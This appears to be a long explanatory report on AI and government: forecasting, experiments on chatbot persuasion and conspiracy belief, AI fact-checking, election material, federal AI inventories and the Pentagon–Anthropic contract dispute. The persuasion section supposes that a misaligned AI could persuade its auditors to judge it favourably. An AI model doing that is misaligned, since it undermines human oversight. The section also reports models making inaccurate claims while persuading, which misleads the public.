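### From forecast to decision

No public evidence yet shows that an AI forecast has changed a government's decision. There is little evidence that crowd forecasts have done so, even though governments have experimented with them for more than 20 years.

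In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, but cancelled it almost immediately after senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. From 2011 to 2015, the research agency for US intelligence ran a large forecasting tournament. Philip Tetlock's team won, and its work led to the company Good Judgment, whose customers now include governments. US agencies also ran an internal prediction market during the 2010s, and Britain started a forecasting tournament for its officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020.

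Accurate forecasts did not become a regular part of US intelligence reports. For *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis* (2023), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why. The main barriers were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what forecasting platforms could do. Cheaper AI forecasts might reduce that ignorance, but they would do little to persuade decision-makers who don't want probabilities or analysts who see the forecasts as competition.

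Alexander hopes that people will trust an AI's forecast more readily than an expert's, but his own experience suggests otherwise. He asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch estimated 1% and Preseen 2.2%. His movement had committed much of its money and effort to such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside the range where these systems forecast well. He may be right, and even a small chance of a very valuable treaty could justify the effort. But officials could use the same argument to dismiss any forecast they dislike, especially about stronger AI, where nobody can check the system's record.

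Officials could also make the opposite mistake and accept an AI forecast without checking it, as some do with other AI output. One precaution is to publish AI forecasts beside human ones and keep a record of the results. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, does this. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies' systems, along with the systems' reasons. A regulator could copy the format for questions about AI at little cost.

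Agencies would find forecasts harder to ignore if they decided in advance how to respond to them. Xavier's proposal to tighten controls automatically after certain incidents could also cover forecasts. For example, an agency might commit to opening a review whenever the median of several independent forecasts gives a dangerous new ability more than a 20% chance of appearing within a year. The forecasts would have to come from suppliers with no stake in the answer, which is difficult because xAI and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models, also have some of the best forecasting systems.

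Such a rule would also complicate the scoring. If a forecast of an accident leads an agency to prevent it, the forecaster gets a worse score even though the forecast was useful. The agency could reduce this problem by asking forecasters about things it doesn't control, such as what a new model will be able to do, and having its own staff assess the potential harm.

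## Persuasion, accuracy and the supply of news

A forecast that a new model will be dangerous is of little use if nobody believes it. To govern a technology, officials and voters have to notice problems, agree on basic facts and judge whether a response is working. They do most of this through news and conversation, and AI now plays a part in both. Suppose attackers use AI to shut down a hospital's computers. If half the public thinks the attack never happened and many others blame the regulator, even a regulator with skilled staff will struggle to win support for new rules.

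In experiments, a conversation with AI can move people's views several points on a 100-point scale, towards the truth or away from it. There is far less evidence on whether everyday use has changed what whole populations believe.

### How far AI can shift people's views

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average setup raised final ratings by 9.4 points compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

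Supplying information was the most effective strategy. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

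Rules aimed at the largest models would miss much of the problem of AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open model with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could do the same without any AI company's permission.

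The more persuasive setups were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. They estimated that a setup designed purely for persuasion would move people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, with 30% (between six and seven) inaccurate. The average setup made fewer than six claims, with 16% (about one) inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to make things up increased its inaccuracy but not its persuasiveness. A developer could therefore probably make a persuasive model more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

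Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections and published them in *Nature* the same year. The 2,306 US participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reported that a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

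In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. About a third of the persuasive effect in the US remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these shifts with political advertising, which they say realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a Trump voter whose support for Harris rises from 5 to 9 out of 100 will still vote for Trump, so a four-point shift in ratings produces a much smaller shift in vote share.

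Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Even by those figures, the message alone achieved about two thirds of the conversation's effect. Short messages may matter more in practice, because campaigns can put them in front of millions of people who would never spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot.

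### AI against expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested AI against highly trained people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

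Most of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it produced 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. These results make Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction look weaker, but giving a few pence to charity is very different from handing savings to a fraudster. The experiments also covered only written conversation between strangers.

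Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. If a campaign got 5% of voters to have a conversation that moved each of them ten points, the average across all voters would move half a point that day. If opinions then faded at the same rate as the AI's effect did, less than a tenth of a point would remain by the following year. Half a point can decide a close election, especially if the conversations happen in the final week. The effect on a slow debate about how to regulate AI would depend more on how often people talk to these systems, and no experiment here followed people through months of repeated conversations.

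Experience with AI has shown little sign so far of teaching people to resist its persuasion, though supporters of early deployment might hope it would. The US voters' views shifted even though they knew what the chatbot was for, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Participants in their own experiments could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These experiments were too short to show whether years of use might teach people to resist.

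Two of the dangers Hackenburg and colleagues describe bear directly on governing stronger AI. Even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for, which would matter a great deal in a dispute over regulating those suppliers. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend might also persuade its auditors to judge it favourably. Auditors should know their subject better than survey participants know British policy, so the experiments are only weak evidence about how auditors would respond.

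### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability to supply facts can correct mistakes. In 2024 Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which researchers had generally found very hard to change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants and tried to find out why it worked. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it, then had an AI respond to their reasons.

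In the first of two experiments, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100. In the second it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Most people still believed the theory afterwards. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second.

Costello and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points. Framing the exchange as a debate, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, and halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference. However, a loss of up to half the effect could easily have gone undetected in each comparison. A single tailored message was about 79% as effective as a conversation. A health agency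 or election office could send such messages without building a chatbot if it knew what people believed and why.

AI can promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it can debunk them. In the main experiments of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued for or against it.

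| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after the AI argued for the theory | Belief after the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Up 13.6 points | Down 12.1 points |
| Standard version | Up 11.9 points | Down 12.9 points |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | Up 4.6 points | Down 11.0 points |

The standard version's safeguards made little difference, because it promoted the theories in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. Adding a one-line instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the helpful one almost intact. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, which is a modest point in favour of iterative deployment. Improved safeguards don't help against somebody who runs an open model with the safeguards removed.

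People who heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard it argue against one did, and their trust in AI rose more. An agency that judged a chatbot by how much users liked it could therefore pick one that misleads them. A second conversation, in which the AI rebutted its own false claims, reduced belief in the conspiracy theory to below its level before the first conversation. But unlike an election office trying to undo a rumour, the researchers knew exactly who had heard which falsehood.

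### Finding common ground and checking posts

People who agree on the facts still have to decide what to do. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to help with this. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then applies a ranked-choice voting rule to the predictions and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms of it, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

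In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the makeup of the UK population. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, so its advantage was modest.

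Speed may be the greater attraction of AI mediation. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys after extensive public consultation. Doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes. Writing statements was presumably a small part of those 20 years, so to shorten such a process much, AI would also have to help find participants, collect evidence and get officials to act.

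The system also has flaws that matter for public consent. After the round of criticism, it tended to give minority views weight out of proportion to their numbers, which some people would welcome and others would call unfair. One critic, Volpe, argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, since Habermas himself did not treat consensus as its goal. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites research in which some groups were much less willing than others to accept AI in the process. A group can also agree on something false, because the Habermas Machine builds its statements from what participants already think, and a shared mistake could easily survive every round.

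AI fact-checking has seen more real use than AI mediation. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes that correct or add context to posts, and X shows a note widely only if enough other volunteers rate it helpful. X now also accepts notes from AI programs. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature, added in February 2026, in which X's model Grok drafts a note and volunteers suggest improvements. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that the number of helpful notes on X grew by 86% with the support of AI writers. Most of the AI notes rated helpful appeared on posts for which no person had proposed a note.

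*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test with a less favourable result for one AI writer. Based on volunteers' ratings, X classed 13% of its notes as helpful, against 18% of human notes. The test was somewhat unfair to the AI because it submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and X's scoring penalises notes with few ratings. The AI writer still had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers, which is possible if a minority of skilled people write a large share of the human notes.

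Community Notes show that AI can increase the supply of corrections while people keep the final say, but they are weaker evidence about whether corrections change beliefs. A "helpful" rating shows that volunteers liked a note, but not that the note was correct or changed any reader's mind. The system also depends on volunteers to rate every note, and AI can produce notes much faster than people can read them.

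### AI answers about the news

Most people who ask AI about current events want information, and nobody has told the model to persuade them. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or out-of-date information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. The EBU attributed most of Gemini's problems to poor sourcing. The assistants had improved a little since a smaller BBC study earlier that year.

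An error rate this high is alarming, but it doesn't show whether people who use AI end up worse informed. That depends on what they would have relied on otherwise, which might be a good newspaper or a headline a friend shared. The audit is also old for this field, and no one seems to have published a full repeat with 2026 models.

Tests from autumn 2026 cover a narrower question, whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where the model guessed instead of declining to answer. In late October it found a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it found a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

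Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the remaining 30 wrongly, it makes about 18 errors and declines to answer 12 times. If the second answers 4% of them wrongly, it makes about one error and declines 29 times. An official preparing a briefing would be much safer using the second, even though both give the same number of correct answers. A model can also score well on this measure while answering very few questions correctly, as long as it declines to answer the rest.

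Google's assistant did worst in the news audit, and a year later Google's models had the lowest rates of guessing. The two tests measure different skills, since a model that rarely guesses can still misquote a news report. But the contrast suggests that last year's results are a poor basis for choosing an assistant. Rates of guessing also vary widely among the latest models, so frequent guessing is no longer unavoidable. A government could set a limit on guessing for the tools it buys, although it has little say over which ones the public uses.

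### Who gets news from AI, and who pays for reporting

In 2025 about 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants to get it, rising to 15% of those under 25, according to Reuters Institute figures cited by EBU. Many more people now come across AI-written information without asking for it. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported on a survey of US voters before the November 2026 midterms. One in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details in an AI summary on a search page. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source, so people were reading its answers without especially trusting them.

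AI search summaries can take readers away from the organisations whose work they draw on. The Pew Research Center tracked Google searches by American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when one didn't. Part of that gap may come from the type of search, because summaries tend to appear for questions that a sentence or two can answer. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% from the same months a year earlier, and blamed both AI and social media.

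Fewer visits mean less advertising, fewer subscribers and, for Wikipedia, fewer potential volunteers and donors. AI can summarize a story like Takemura's about the suspicious emails in Los Angeles only after somebody has reported it. If publishers cut staff, they could lose slow, expensive work that regulators and voters depend on, such as investigations of agencies and AI companies. Visit counts can't show whether this has happened. A better measure would be how many reporters cover these subjects and how many problems they uncover, compared with what would have happened without AI. That comparison is difficult because newspapers were losing money and staff long before ChatGPT.

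### AI in elections

The 2026 midterms produced far more AI-made political material than any earlier US election. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. It considered the 2026 figure almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. Many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and another a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11".

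An AI-made ad can be accurate, and viewers may treat an obvious fake as a joke, but more realistic fakes were also easy to make. When researchers asked leading chatbots for misleading election images, several produced lifelike images of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

Campaigns have also begun trying to influence the chatbots themselves. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change those answers. A conservative group run by Eric Wilson has studied which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," Wilson told *The Atlantic*. None of the persuasion experiments tested this, because the researchers told each model which side to argue for. A voter who asks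 a neutral question could get an answer that a campaign has shaped, without either the voter or the AI company noticing.

Election officials had less help against such tactics than before. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and technology companies had weakened before the midterms, just as AI was making it cheaper for foreign governments to produce and spread deceptive messages. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, which studies elections and voting rights, said that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI is part of the reason. If elections go worse from now on, it will be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of weaker cooperation.

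None of these reports measures what the electorate came to believe. A count of ads doesn't show how many viewers were fooled, and a survey of AI use doesn't show what users learned. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people factual questions over months or years, record which AI systems they used, and compare them with similar people who used little or no AI. Even then, people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, as in the World Bank study of AVA. A search company could largely avoid this problem by switching off AI summaries for a random sample of willing users, then testing what they and the other volunteers know about public affairs. Outside researchers can't run that experiment without the company's help, and a regulator that wanted the results might have to require the company to run it.

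## What governments have deployed and whom they depend on

A regulator that ordered such an experiment would need staff who could check the results, and it would have to confront a company whose products its own officials might use every day. US agencies have adopted AI much faster than they have hired people who understand it. Judging from their records, outside companies also help build most of the systems in full use.

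### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order in 2020. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses in the lists for 2025, up 69% in a year and five times the 710 listed for 2023. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. Clearer instructions about what to report probably explain some of the growth in listed uses, but Brookings thinks much of it is likely real.

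| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses in 2024 | Average uses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 staff) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999 staff) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000 staff) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Large agencies accounted for 76% of all AI uses in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and five of them accounted for more than half. Some of the gap comes from size. An agency with 500 staff and 5 uses has one use per 100 staff, while an agency with 50,000 staff and 211 uses has one per 237. But an agency that has run only five projects has had few chances to learn what goes wrong.

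Many of the uses only streamline office work, but others affect people directly. At the Department of Justice, 170 uses support law enforcement, and at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 166 support health care. Of the projects whose stage agencies recorded, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage. If the other projects are similar, about 1,400 of the 3,600 were in full use.

The lists are an imperfect measure of activity. Some agencies listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata, sometimes more than once, and some listed the same tool separately for several offices. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and the lists leave out whatever DOGE deployed.

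Even a perfect count of agencies' AI tools would be a poor measure of their capacity to govern AI. One agency might list 40 tools that a contractor chose and runs, while another lists four that its own staff picked after testing and rejecting six others. The second agency has probably learned more about AI, but it would rank far lower by count.

An agency must label an AI use "high-impact" if the AI's output is the principal basis for certain important decisions about people. It must then describe how it tested the system before deployment, how it monitors the system, and how people can appeal. In 2025, agencies left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use.

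A blank entry could mean that an agency skipped a test or that it ran the test and didn't record it. Congress and the people affected can't check which. The blanks are also a poor sign for enforcement, because the White House budget office set this rule for agencies under the president's own authority and most entries still didn't meet it. A regulator might do better with private developers, because it can fine them.

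The label has narrowed. The Biden administration applied an equivalent label to systems that "control or significantly influence" a decision. The Trump administration's "principal basis" test is harder to meet. Brookings could match about 200 of the systems with the older label to entries for 2025, and 32 of them had lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

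Automation bias makes the narrower test risky. An officer who accepts a tool's suggestion 99 times out of 100 is technically making the decision, but the tool's suggestions determine almost every outcome. Agencies within the Department of Homeland Security also apply the test differently. The immigration enforcement agency exempted tools that were not the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency labelled such tools high-impact.

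### Fewer specialists

Federal job listings that asked for AI skills rose from none in 2016 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of technical listings. Much of the increase toward the end of that period came from a recruitment drive that the Biden administration began in October 2023. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its report in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

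Agencies may also have lost many of the AI specialists they had just recruited when the administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025. New federal employees are easier to dismiss during a probationary period of up to three years, and at least a quarter of all the AI job listings since 2016 had appeared in 2024 or later. Nobody has published how many of these specialists left.

Job listings are a rough guide to expertise because they don't show who was hired or what existing staff have taught themselves. Some recent advertisements for jobs speeding up AI adoption don't even mention AI. Still, oversight seems unlikely to keep pace when the number of systems rose by 69% and recruitment of specialists fell.

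The administration's main replacement is the US Tech Force, which brings people in for two years, often from industry. This can supply current skills quickly, but each group takes its knowledge with it when it leaves, and someone who expects to return to an AI company may hesitate to challenge one. Brookings recommends pairing these recruits with permanent staff and dealing openly with conflicts of interest.

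Funding is also slow to arrive. Agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the financial year begins, so planning for the year that starts in October 2027 began around April 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra came out. A special fund for modernising technology can provide money faster, and it gave $10 million to the federal AI Safety Institute, but the fund's legal authority lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it.

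### Experience in other countries

Governments elsewhere also use AI more for administration than for policy. In OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, 70% of the countries assessed had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve the design and delivery of policy. These figures come from a 2023 index, so they are a baseline rather than a current estimate, and they exclude the United States and Germany. They also count every country that used AI, regardless of how much it did so.

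Vaintrob fears automation during a crisis, and the OECD gives a related example of governments adopting technology in a rush. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments made years of digital changes in weeks or months, which kept services running but also exposed gaps they are still working to close. The precedent is mildly encouraging, although video calls and online forms were already familiar in 2020, and a frontier model might not be in a future emergency.

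Two well-known failures, which Brookings mentions as warnings, involved much simpler systems. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from benefit recipients based on averaged income. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while unemployed in the second, the scheme assumed they had earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they seemed to have been paid benefits while working.

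Anyone with a payslip could have shown the mistake, yet both governments persisted for years while people complained. Wide deployment, even with obvious victims, did not lead officials to correct the mistake quickly. An error in a language model's reasoning would be harder to find than an error in an average.

### AI in drug review and rule-making

Some uses are close to the core of regulation. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a language model. Elsa summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and helps choose which factories to inspect. After an earlier pilot, the FDA quoted a reviewer as saying that some tasks that had taken three days now took minutes. In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. The agency's leaders replied that using it was voluntary.

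Neither account includes a count of time saved or errors made. The three days are a user's own estimate, like the savings in the Copilot trials, and staff who have to look up every study Elsa cites will save less. Looking up a citation easily exposes an invented study, but a result left out of a real study would be much harder to notice and could matter more in a decision about a drug's safety.

The Department of Transportation has gone further by using AI to write rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. "We want good enough," its general counsel told colleagues. According to notes of a meeting, he expected a first draft within 20 minutes and a version ready for White House review within 30 days.

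As with Copilot, the benefit depends on what officials do with the time saved. They still have to gather evidence, estimate costs, answer objections and defend each rule in court. If they produce more rules with the same staff, each rule will get less attention. Changing a bad safety rule usually means going through the whole process again. No published evidence yet compares these rules with ones that people drafted.

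The clearest gain in Brookings' account is at airports, where facial recognition has helped shorten queues. A survey of more than 13,000 travellers found that opinions of the security agency had improved because staff communicated better, not because of the technology. Facial recognition may have contributed indirectly by freeing staff to talk to people.

### Who builds the systems

Most entries in the 2025 inventory don't record who developed the system. Of the more than 1,600 that do, contractors worked on about 63%, alone or with agency staff. Contractors were involved in 72% of the projects in full use, while the split between contractors and in-house teams was roughly even for projects that agencies had not yet deployed.

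Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, so that newer projects rely less on contractors. Or they may be able to build prototypes but need companies to make them work at scale. Following the same projects for a few years would show which explanation is right, but the government's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identification numbers needed to do this.

The 72% is only a loose measure of supplier dependence. A contractor might be a small consultancy that an agency could replace in a month, while a tool that an agency built itself may send every question to a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and would stop working if that company withdrew the model. How long an agency would need to switch, and how much of its work would stop in the meantime, matter more, as the Pentagon found out in 2026.

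### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations, but they still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

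In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that he had other suppliers and would not let any supplier veto the military's decisions.

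Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally applied the label, which the government had never before applied to a US company.

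Civilian agencies with no part in the dispute lost Claude within days. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Three days after the president's order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would ideally have done before it adopted the model.

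Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation, but it withdrew the main basis for this argument once it was clear that the company can't alter or shut down a model the military has deployed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

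The Pentagon said a week later that the label still stood (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.

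The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

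### Who can refuse whom

The Pentagon was able to leave its supplier, but slowly. It had finished about two thirds of the move away from Claude by June, according to MeriTalk, and stopped using it in early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was more than seven months after the president's order and about five weeks after the target date. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

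Seven months is a short time in government computing, and the Pentagon has more money and engineers than almost any other customer. It also had other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that at the end of August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Gemini. Generals had started calling small AI firms within weeks of the break with Anthropic, according to Stone (2026) in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

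Governments might have fewer suppliers to choose from as AI gets stronger. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for finding and fixing security flaws. White House officials met the company to discuss working together, and press reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The government could do without Claude because several rivals sold similar models, but it was much less willing to do without Mythos, which seemed to have no equal.

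Anthropic could refuse its customer too, but it told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A smaller company, or one that depended mainly on military work, would probably have signed. The government also has powers that don't depend on being a customer. In June, for example, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

People disagree about whether a supplier should be able to refuse lawful uses of its product at all. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military can't plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over those uses. Another argument for this side is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

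Anthropic replies that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a demand from the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk. Both have a commercial interest, but the concern matters for governing stronger AI because regulators need developers to admit what their models can't do safely. Anthropic admitted this about autonomous weapons during the negotiations, and a company that saw the result might keep similar doubts to itself.

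Both sides were also using a contract to settle questions that a legislature would normally decide. The phrase "all lawful uses" would have been much less contentious if Congress had set limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Early deployment exposed this gap in the law, as its supporters would hope, but by then the technology was already part of military operations and the two sides were arguing under a three-day deadline.

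### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel launched a war against Iran on 28 February, the day after the president told agencies to drop Claude. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's platform for gathering and analysing intelligence. Claude was reportedly one of the models inside it. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

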